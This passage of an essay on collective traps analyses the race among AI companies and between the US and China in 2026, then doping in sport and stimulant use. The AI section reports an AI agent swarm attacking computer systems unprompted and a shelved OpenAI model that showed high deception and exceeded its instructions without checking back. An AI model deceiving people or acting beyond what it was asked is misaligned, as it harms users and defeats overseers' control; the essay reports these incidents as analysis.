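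The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but did not gain lasting control over the Soviet Union, which is some evidence that the winner's advantage can be limited. AI could be different if it sped up its own development, so that a small lead kept growing. But *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog, points out that the futures in which winning matters most are also the ones in which losing control of the AI is most dangerous. People who treat AI as an ordinary technology when they discuss its dangers, and as a decisive one when they discuss China, are assuming a low *C* and a high *W*, which are probably inconsistent.

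Other quantities are easier to measure. Outsiders can count the leading developers, compare their published systems and estimate how many chips each has, though they would miss secret work. Developers could record how many weeks each safety test adds to a release, which would show how much caution slows them down. If the delay is small, a developer gains little by cutting corners in any of these models.

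Each side's choice also depends on its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose *D* = 9 for both governments, but one puts the chance of disaster at 20% and its rival puts it at 1%. The worried government would join a pause, but its rival would race whatever the worried government did. The worried government would then do better to race too, unless it could change its rival's mind.

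## The race between AI companies and between states

In the second half of 2026, many of the people who build the most advanced AI systems said publicly that the work should go more slowly but that competition prevents them from slowing down. If they are right, their companies are in a collective trap. It could be a prisoner's dilemma, where each company would press ahead even if its rivals slowed down, or a stag hunt, where each would slow down if it were sure the others would too. But the companies might work at about this speed even without rivals, in which case there is no trap.

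### What the companies' own people say

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a short public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It adds that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

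The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down. This is a smaller request than asking anybody to slow down now, and people who disagree about whether a slowdown is necessary can all support it.

Some signatories added personal comments, which fit different games. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally, which is true of both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt whose players distrust each other. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement helps create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge is most useful in a stag hunt. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI thought that pressing ahead is by default in the interest of individual companies and countries, which sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma.

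### Amodei's plan and his rivals' agreement

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

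He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

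A company acting alone can take only the first step. The second depends on rivals and may also depend on the law, because American competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support for this reason. But according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

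The rival company heads agreed with Amodei within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published at 10 a.m., and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed at 7 p.m. but added that the details needed work.

They had other reasons to agree. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* recounts that a few days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that a public commitment to safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Musk also had a commercial tie to Anthropic, a major customer for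 his data centres (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

Aumann's doubt about cheap talk applies here, since even a company that intends to continue at full speed gains if its rivals slow down. The agreement makes it easier to start negotiating, but it is little evidence of what any company would do if the others slowed down.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned to legislation, calling for a law with five elements. Three would let outsiders see what companies are doing: compulsory risk assessments, tests and audits, and evaluators embedded in each company. The other two would restrict how fast companies work, through a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a slower pace for the most advanced AI in general. Amodei still rejected stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Someone in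 a prisoner's dilemma should ask for a law, just as a hockey player who plays without a helmet should vote for a rule requiring everyone to wear one.

### What the companies have done since

Promises are a poor guide to intentions unless they cost something, and the companies' actions since the summer vary a good deal in cost.

| Action | Cost | What limited the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the July statement or endorsing Amodei's essay | almost nothing | neither committed anybody to slow down by any date |
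| Anthropic lets in outside evaluators | staff time, money, and a risk of embarrassment or leaks | Anthropic can remove confidential material from what they publish |
| OpenAI shelves a finished model | lost sales and several weeks of lost lead | the model had faults that customers would have disliked, and a successor soon followed |
| OpenAI postpones its stock market listing | no money yet from public investors | it could still raise billions privately |
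| Six companies sign the White House accord | little so far | it is voluntary, and close rivals accepted the same terms |

Anthropic carried out its promise about evaluators within about a month. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees received workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

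Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture for similar work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. A billion dollars is a large sum for safety testing, but it is a little over 1% of the roughly $81 billion Anthropic raised by selling shares to the public in November.

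METR's first results show both the value and the limits of this access. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Readers of the public statement could easily have imagined a much smaller speed-up.

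METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. If so, the secrecy may itself be a precaution, but it also means outsiders must take METR's conclusions largely on trust. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but those supervisors have a government's legal powers behind them.

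The most expensive act of restraint was probably OpenAI's. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

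OpenAI lost some sales and perhaps some customers by cancelling the model. But a company that cared only about profit might also have withheld a model that lies and exceeds its instructions, because it could harm paying customers. In Kydd's model of reassurance, a sacrifice is convincing only if a hostile player would not make it, and OpenAI's decision does not clearly meet that condition. OpenAI had also released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November, at most seven weeks after the cancelled model's planned release.

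In August, OpenAI said it would slow work on Astra because of cybersecurity concerns, but it launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more models later that month. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings, months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

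### The stock market and the White House

Going public gives a company shareholders who mostly want growth, and ties its employees' savings to the share price. Altman gave OpenAI's safety work as a reason to stay private, and said the company would wait to go public until it could make confident safety decisions. But private investors also want returns, and OpenAI was at the same time seeking at least $30 billion from them at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

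Anthropic went ahead with its listing on 19 November, two months after its chief executive had called for a slowdown. In its prospectus, which was leaked, the company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The Associated Press reported, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), that the shares rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Talk of slowing down evidently didn't deter investors. They may have thought that careful development would be more profitable in the long run, or that Anthropic wouldn't slow down much.

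On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and that the commitments are voluntary. According to Basu, the one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it a start, and David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility.

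The accord later gained deadlines. According to Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These dates will make delays easy to notice, but the accord still contains no penalty, and its main terms concern how companies check their work rather than how fast they work.

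### Which game are the companies playing?

The best evidence would be what companies do when a rival actually holds back, and OpenAI's cancelled release is one imperfect case. Six weeks later, on 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, the research group Epoch AI gave it a record 174 on an index that combines many tests of AI ability. GPT-6 Astra had set the previous record, 169, in September. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain would normally have taken about four months, but this one took about two.

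This looks more like a prisoner's dilemma than a stag hunt, in which a company might have responded to a rival's restraint by showing restraint too. But OpenAI had only rejected one faulty model and had not offered to slow down in general, so Anthropic had little to reciprocate. Anthropic had also probably done much of the work on Fable 5.2 before September. Models released in mid-2027 will be better evidence of whether the calls for pacing changed anything.

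A company has more reason to withhold a plainly defective model, because it would bear much of the cost of releasing it, through lost customers, lawsuits and repairs. In the adoption game's terms, the cost *c* of releasing the model exceeds the sum of the absolute benefit *b* and the gain *g* from being ahead. Restraint is then stable, and if rivals' releases do not make holding back much worse for the company, it should hold back whatever they do. OpenAI's decision may be an example. The trap is more likely to involve models that work well enough to sell but carry a small chance of a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

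Even if the companies are in a stag hunt over the general pace, their number makes trust difficult. In the earlier example with two sides, each should hold back only if it is at least 75% sure that the other will. Suppose six companies face the same payoffs, and cooperation fails if even one presses ahead. If each company is 90% sure that any given rival will hold back, and treats the rivals' choices as independent, it is only 59% sure that all five will, so it presses ahead. It would need to be about 94% sure of each. Outside evaluators could help provide that confidence, but only if every company has them and they can report on its pace.

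Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more careful, which he calls a race to the top. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This would make a precaution a positional benefit, since a company gains staff by being more careful than its rivals. On the day Amodei announced Anthropic's embedded evaluators, Altman promised to copy the practice, which fits this account.

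Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top, and that this encourages its rivals to join both races. He thinks the standards at the top are still far too low to make this worthwhile. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead also accelerates the field. A precaution that helps a company recruit may spread easily, but it is much harder for better job applicants to make up for a long delay to a profitable model.

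### The United States and China

The usual objection to American companies slowing down is that China would catch up. Sacks and others raised it within hours of Amodei's first essay, and Berkowitz remarked that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei accepted much of this, writing that if democratic countries slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them and create a serious danger to national security.

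This limits how much time they can gain. Suppose American companies are ahead by the amount of progress they would make in six months at full speed.

| American speed | Chinese speed | Months until China catches up | Delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | 24 | 6 months |
| 50% | 100% | 12 | 6 months |
| 50% | 75% | 24 | 12 months |
| 50% | 50% | never | no fixed limit |

If China continues at full speed, the delay equals the Americans' original lead, however sharply they slow down. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. With a six-month lead, democratic countries could not gain that much time by slowing down on their own without losing it.

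The table treats the two countries' speeds as independent, which makes slowing down look worse than it may be. Chinese laboratories learn from American ones by reading their research and, in some cases, by training on the outputs of their models. If the American laboratories slow down, the Chinese ones have less to copy and may slow down too.

Chip controls are the main American tool for directly slowing China's AI development. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic likewise argues, in a paper on American and Chinese prospects in 2028, that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that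 one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The comparison covers only two sites, but it suggests a wide gap between the countries.

Chinese companies have partly made up for this by renting chips in other countries. An American rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips abroad. If all Chinese companies slowed down as much, the last row of the table would apply. But Moonshot has an interest in portraying the controls as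 harmful, and Chinese chips are improving.

The export controls also make an agreement harder to reach. Amodei wants the United States to pursue cooperation on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. Chinese leaders could see an equal limit on the pace of AI development, combined with a chip embargo, as a deal that would keep China behind permanently. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard keeps racing in such cases even when the leader would prefer to pause.

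The American and Chinese governments have both sent mixed messages. The Trump administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race* in July 2025, and in September 2026 the president blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears about AI. By November, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, while Chinese policy continued to support domestic chips and models.

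Amodei's November essay also credits the White House with steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which it announced around a Chinese state visit in September. A hotline would require little of either side and could stop a government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, but it would not make either side build AI more slowly.

The two governments may be in several games at once, depending on what they are trying to agree on. ABC News describes possible agreements of increasing difficulty from Amodei's first essay. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as helping people make biological weapons. Neither government would gain much if only its public chatbots helped terrorists, so each has reason to ban such uses regardless of what the other does. This is hardly a trap, since an agreement would mainly record what both sides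 want anyway.

A harder agreement would have both countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. Testing takes time, but it also protects the country that does it, so this agreement might be a stag hunt. The hardest agreement would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. A country could gain a lot by secretly breaking it, and a government that thinks disaster unlikely would face a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. That is plausible if both countries slow down, but each must be able to tell whether the other has.

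The American and Chinese governments may also judge the danger differently. In the example from LessWrong, racing against a rival that pauses broke even at a 10% chance of disaster. Trump's public remarks suggest that he thinks the chance is low. Chinese leaders have said much less about loss of control over advanced AI, so their view is harder to guess.

### Is there really a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies global risks at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that China was racing towards superintelligence, and that American companies and politicians had promoted the idea anyway. He and Stephen Cave had warned in 2018 that talk of a race can do harm even if no race exists, because it encourages people to cut corners and discourages them from discussing the dangers openly.

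Some of China's actions support him. In August 2025 its government published a plan called "AI Plus", which focuses on getting AI into factories, hospitals and public services. That year, Chinese regulators also told companies to stop buying some of Nvidia's chips. This would be odd in a short, all-out race, although the aim may have been to build up domestic suppliers for a longer one. The US government has not acted entirely as if it were in a winner-takes-all race either. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

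Still, Chinese companies do compete at the frontier, and some openly want to go as far as the Americans. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Even if the Chinese government is mainly interested in using AI in factories and hospitals, the country's companies can still race, and the government could quickly change its priorities if it became convinced that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

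In a stag hunt, a country that would otherwise have held back races because it believes its rival is racing. The United States did this in the 1950s, when it overestimated the Soviet missile programme. In a prisoner's dilemma, both countries would race anyway, so the belief changes little. People who call the race self-fulfilling are therefore assuming, usually without saying so, that at least one side would prefer mutual restraint.

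In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that governments are giving up safety rules in the hope of a lead that will not last. He reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that it is foolish to accept lasting danger in return for a temporary advantage. He also argues that clear rules can help companies, since uncertainty about liability discourages investment, and that deregulation leaves each country more exposed to attacks made with AI.

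A short lead matters if something decisive happens during it, and the people who worry most about recursive self-improvement think that something might. Abiri's argument is more convincing for rules that delay a company by a few days than for rules that delay it by a year. Many safety tests probably cause only short delays, and a government that drops those tests for fear of China gives up protection for almost no gain in speed.

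### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Other critics think companies are calling for a slowdown to protect their own position. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire accused Anthropic of using real geopolitical dangers to justify rules that would cement its dominance. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, everybody would know they had been seeking favourable regulation or trying to influence an election.

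Sacks's test cannot show whether a company sincerely wants everyone to slow down. A sincere company caught in a prisoner's dilemma would keep going until the others were bound too, and a company that was only pretending would also keep going.

The rules a company asks for are more revealing, because some of them would burden it more than its smaller rivals. In a statement on American AI leadership, Amodei pointed out that Anthropic supported exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million from a Californian safety law, and had proposed an early version of the exemption. In his November essay, he also opposed weakening companies' liability for harm and wanted states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A company seeking only protection from competitors would probably not support rules that expose it to more lawsuits.

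Other requests fit the critics' account better. Anthropic wants the US government to block sales of the best chips to China, which would hold back Chinese competitors that offer cheaper models. It also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models. That could most affect developers who let anyone download their models, since they cannot withdraw them afterwards. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, parts of which would have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that the company called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

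A rule can serve its sponsor's interests and still be good for everyone else. If a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would prevent a catastrophe, the public should want it even if Anthropic profits from it. But a sponsor's stake in a rule is a good reason to let somebody else write the details, such as how the government would measure speed and which companies the limit would cover.

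## Enhancing people to win: sport, study and war

People also compete through human enhancement, the use of drugs, devices or genetic methods to raise physical or mental abilities above their usual level. In sport the benefit is almost entirely positional, because a race has one winner however fast everyone runs.

### The doping game

Haugen (2023), in *The doping dilemma is not the only dilemma in sport*, credits Gunnar Breivik, a Norwegian philosopher of sport, with first describing doping as a prisoner's dilemma, in 1987. In a simple version, two equally good athletes compete for a prize worth *W*, and a drug guarantees victory over a clean rival. The drug does health damage worth *h*. With probability *q*, testers catch the user, who then pays a penalty *F*. The expected cost of doping is therefore *h* + *qF*. (Haugen uses a single cost that falls only on athletes who get caught, but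 drugs also harm those who escape.)

Against a clean rival, doping raises an athlete's expected winnings from *W*/2 to *W*. Against a doped rival, it raises them from 0 to *W*/2. The gain is *W*/2 either way, so doping is the best choice whatever the rival does if

*W*/2 > *h* + *qF*

With *W* = 100, *h* = 10 and *F* = 100, one athlete's payoffs are:

| Chance of detection | Both clean | Only this athlete dopes | Both dope | Only the rival dopes | Result |
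|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 90 | 40 | 0 | both dope |
| 0.2 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 0 | both dope |
| 0.5 | 50 | 40 | −10 | 0 | both stay clean |

The athletes stop doping when the chance of detection reaches 0.4. Below that, testing leaves them worse off than no testing, because they still dope and also face penalties. Haugen (2004), in *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game*, drew the same conclusion about anti-doping work that has little effect.

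Haugen shows that training, better shoes and stricter diets can also be prisoner's dilemmas, so the game alone doesn't explain why sports should ban drugs but allow punishing training. The case for treating drugs differently has to depend on the size of *h*, or on what athletes and spectators think a race is for.

Athletes may also dislike winning unfairly. *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game Reconsidered* (Eber, 2008) showed that this can turn the doping game into a stag hunt. Suppose the chance of detection is 0.2 and an athlete feels a loss of 25 from beating a clean rival by doping. Doping alone is then worth 45, less than the 50 from a clean contest, so two athletes who trust each other can stay clean. But doping is the better choice for anyone who thinks the rival is more than 20% likely to dope. Rumours about how many others are doping can therefore strongly affect whether an athlete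 dopes.

### How many athletes dope?

Drug tests catch few athletes. According to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, 0.5% of results were positive at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and 3.6% at the Pan-Arab Games in Doha that year. Ulrich, Pope and colleagues (2018) questioned 2,167 athletes at these events for *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, using a method that let them admit doping safely.

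Each athlete thought of somebody whose date of birth they knew. If it fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether that person was born in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athletes answered whether they themselves had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Nobody else could tell which question a "yes" referred to, but the total can be used to estimate how many doped. About a third of the athletes get the birthday question and half of those should say yes, or 17% of the whole group. If 46% of the group says yes, the other 29% must come from the two thirds who got the doping question, so about 44% of athletes doped.

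The estimates were 43.6% for Daegu and 57.1% for Doha. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) estimated 21.2% and 10.6% from a second survey at the same events. In that survey, athletes read four harmless statements and one about doping, and reported only how many of the five were true. Petróczi and colleagues added that most comparable studies find rates between 0 and 25%, and warned against assuming that the higher figure is closer to the truth.

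Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* that the lower figures came from different answers, although some later writers described them as a reanalysis of the original data. They also noted that the counting method put dietary supplement use at 8.6%, when other studies of elite athletes find about 70%. Athletes had to count in their heads and may have missed some true statements. If they missed a quarter of them, a true doping rate of 55% would come out as about 11%. Ulrich and colleagues still defend rates of at least 30% in Daegu and 45% in Doha.

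The supplement figure casts serious doubt on the lower estimates, especially the one for Doha, though it doesn't prove the higher ones. Blood samples provide a separate check on one kind of doping. Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, estimated that 18% of the endurance athletes at Daegu had manipulated their blood. Even if only 21% of all the athletes there had doped, that would be about forty times the share of tests that were positive. Athletes are tested many times in a career, so their overall chance of getting caught is higher than at one championship, but a single test evidently deters very little.

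### What better testing changed

The hormone erythropoietin (EPO) makes the body produce more red blood cells. Schumacher (2016) writes in *Doping and anti-doping in cycling* that a course of EPO raises maximum oxygen uptake by about 6%, in sports where less than 1% often separates first place from tenth. Before there was a test for EPO, cycling authorities barred men from starting a race if red cells made up more than 50% of their blood. Riders dosed themselves up to the limit, and some diluted their blood with saline before the check. A urine test came into use in 2003, but it could detect EPO for only hours or days.

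The athlete biological passport, which cycling introduced in 2008, tests for the effects of doping instead of the drug itself. Software calculates each athlete's normal range from their earlier blood tests. If a new result falls outside that range, an expert who doesn't know the athlete's name examines the record. A case can go ahead only if three experts independently conclude that doping is the likely cause. The athlete then has a chance to explain.

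In professional cycling, very high and very low levels of young red blood cells, both signs of EPO use, almost disappeared after 2008. Iljukov, Kauppi and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between Implementation of the Athlete Biological Passport and Female Elite Runners’ Performance*, compared women's times at the Russian championships in 2008–2012 and 2013–2017. Times slowed by 2.0% to 3.4% in four of five events, and the number of runners who met international qualifying standards fell from 75 to 50. Authorities eventually punished 40 of the 75 from the earlier period for doping. But the study has no comparison country, and other investigations into Russian doping were under way in the later years.

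The blood passport's effect is harder to see elsewhere. Faiss and colleagues estimated that 18% of endurance athletes at the 2011 world championships had blood doped, compared with 15% in 2013, a difference that could be due to chance. In *The effect of doping, anti-doping measures, and sociological factors*, Dragcevic, Jaksic and colleagues (2025) found that the passport was associated with fewer of the best times ever run in the women's 800 metres, but not in the other five events they studied.

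The record may be mixed because the passport does more to limit how much athletes dope than to stop them from doping. Small doses may leave an athlete's test results within their normal range. Smaller doses would still reduce the health damage and the unfair advantage, much as a cap on missiles can make two countries safer without disarming them. Schumacher also found that cyclists had switched to painkillers and other drugs that were legal at the time but had serious side effects.

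### Would athletes die to win?

The famous claim that half of elite athletes would accept death in exchange for victory rests on a poorly documented survey. If the claim is true, hardly any penalty could deter them from doping. In 1984 the physician Bob Goldman wrote that he had asked 198 top athletes whether they would take a magic drug that let them win everything for five years and then killed them, and that 103 said yes. Moston, Hutchinson and Engelberg (2017), in *Dying to Win?*, found that Goldman had never properly described how he chose or questioned these athletes, and that later writers had added details with no basis in the original. Despite these flaws, the head of Britain's anti-doping agency cited the result to a parliamentary inquiry in 2016.

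Connor, Woolf and Mazanov (2013), in *Would they dope?*, put versions of the question to 212 athletes at a track meeting in Canada. Only two said they would take an illegal drug that guaranteed Olympic gold and death within five years. Thirteen would take it if it were legal, and 25, or 12%, would take an illegal and undetectable drug with no mention of death. These athletes were young and only a fifth had competed internationally, so the sample may leave out the most driven athletes. The question also omits the main pressure to dope, which is the belief that rivals already do.

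### The Enhanced Games

The first Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas in May 2026, let athletes openly take performance-enhancing drugs that American regulators had approved for medical use. The event had 42 competitors and offered over $6 million in prizes for swimming, sprinting and weightlifting (McDonald, 2026, *Sport or circus?*). Its founder, Aron D'Souza, had promised to break world records and change the course of humanity (Bangor University, 2026), and the company behind it had just listed on the stock market at a value of about $1.2 billion.

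The results were modest. The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev earned a $1 million bonus by swimming 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds. He beat the official record by only 0.07 seconds, wearing a suit banned in ordinary competition (Irish Examiner, *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken*, 2026). Fred Kerley, who had predicted that somebody would destroy Usain Bolt's 100 metres record of 9.58 seconds, won the event in 9.97, a time that would have put him last at the Paris Olympics (Outlook India, *Enhanced Games 2026*, 2026). Athletes who said they were clean won several events against enhanced rivals. Front Office Sports' *Clean Athletes Stole the Show at the Enhanced Games* (2026) called this the night's unexpected result.

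So the drugs did not guarantee victory over a clean rival, although the doping game assumes they do. Weaker drugs are easier to deter. If a drug raises the chance of winning from 50% to 70% instead of 100%, the gain from doping falls from 50 to 20, and with *h* = 10 and *F* = 100, a detection chance of just over 0.1 is enough to deter it. But the event was a poor test of how well doping works, because the field was small and competitors chose whether to take drugs, and the fastest may have felt the least need for them.

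The Games are also weak evidence of what would happen if all sports lifted their bans. In the first row of the table above, both athletes dope and each gets 40, which is better than the 20 they get under weak testing but worse than the 50 they get when testing works. The 40 assumes a fixed dose. If athletes could raise their doses as freely as rivals raise their effort in a Tullock contest, the same prize would lead each to accept health damage of 25. Medical supervisors could set a maximum dose, but officials would then have to test for excess doses, and cycling's 50% rule shows how athletes respond to such limits.

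A separate league for enhanced athletes could still leave ordinary sport unchanged, provided it kept testing for drugs. In *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games, Getting Paid* (Stewart, 2026), the American swimmer Hunter Armstrong says that eight national-team swimmers had asked how to enter the next Enhanced Games. Armstrong had raced clean, so their interest may have more to do with prize money than with drugs.

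### Stimulants for study and work

Students and workers take prescription stimulants mainly to concentrate and stay awake. They usually take methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), amphetamine (in Adderall) or modafinil, a treatment for the sleep disorder narcolepsy. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined the results of experiments on healthy adults who had taken a single dose. Methylphenidate improved performance on mental tests by 0.21 standard deviations on average and modafinil by 0.12, while amphetamine had no clear overall effect.

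An improvement of 0.21 standard deviations would raise a person's chance of beating an equally able rival from 50% to about 56%. The relative gain is larger where few succeed: if only the top 10% win a place, a typical applicant's chance rises from 10% to about 14%. These estimates hold only if laboratory gains carry over to real work, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy people either a stimulant or a placebo, then asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a bag's weight limit. On stimulants, people worked longer and made more moves but chose worse combinations. In a 2017 trial, chess players on stimulants thought for longer and lost more games on time. Their results improved only when the researchers adjusted for the extra thinking time. Amelia Arria and colleagues followed American students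 for two years and found no improvement in grades among those who started taking stimulants without a prescription.

Estimates of use vary with who is surveyed and how they are asked. Sean McCabe and colleagues surveyed nearly 11,000 American students in 2001 and found that 4.1% had used prescription stimulants non-medically in the past year. Rates at individual colleges ranged from zero to 25% and were higher where admission was more competitive. In the Global Drug Survey, the share of respondents using drugs to improve mental performance rose from 5% in 2015 to 14% in 2017, but people who take drugs are more likely to answer that survey. Indirect questioning, like the birthday method for athletes, usually produces higher estimates. In a 2013 study of German surgeons, 9% admitted on an ordinary questionnaire to having used drugs to enhance their mood or thinking, while the indirect estimate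 was 20%. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* cites a survey of about 3,000 triathletes by Dietz and colleagues, which estimated that 15% had used drugs for mental performance in the past year and 13% for physical performance.

Some people take these drugs because others do. In a 2013 study, Sebastian Sattler and colleagues described imaginary drugs and situations to students at four German universities. Most students were unwilling to take anything, but peer pressure and the performance of fellow students affected their willingness, and those who knew more users were more willing. The surgeons who felt more pressure to perform at work were also more likely to have used drugs. In a voluntary online poll of *Nature* readers in 2008, a third of respondents said they would feel pressure to give such drugs to their children if other children at school took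 them.

A race can start even if the drugs do nothing, because people act on what they believe. Suppose two students compete for a prize worth 100 and wrongly think a pill costing 10 raises the chance of beating a rival without it to 70%. Each expects a net gain of 10 from taking the pill, whether or not the other takes it. Both therefore take it, but each still wins half the time and has spent 10 on the pill. Neither learns of the mistake, because they would also expect an even contest if the pill worked and both had taken it.

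Students could race to take stimulants that don't help them if they overestimate both the drugs' benefits and how many of their peers misuse them. There is evidence of both errors. In a 2013 experiment by Irena Ilieva and colleagues, healthy volunteers did no better overall on a set of mental tests after taking Adderall than after taking a placebo, but they thought they had. McCabe found in another survey that 70% of students at one university overestimated how many of their peers misused stimulants. Such a race is not strictly a collective trap, because a student who stopped would lose nothing. Accurate information could end it, whereas telling cyclists the truth about EPO would only have encouraged them to take it, because EPO works.

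### Stimulants in the Second World War

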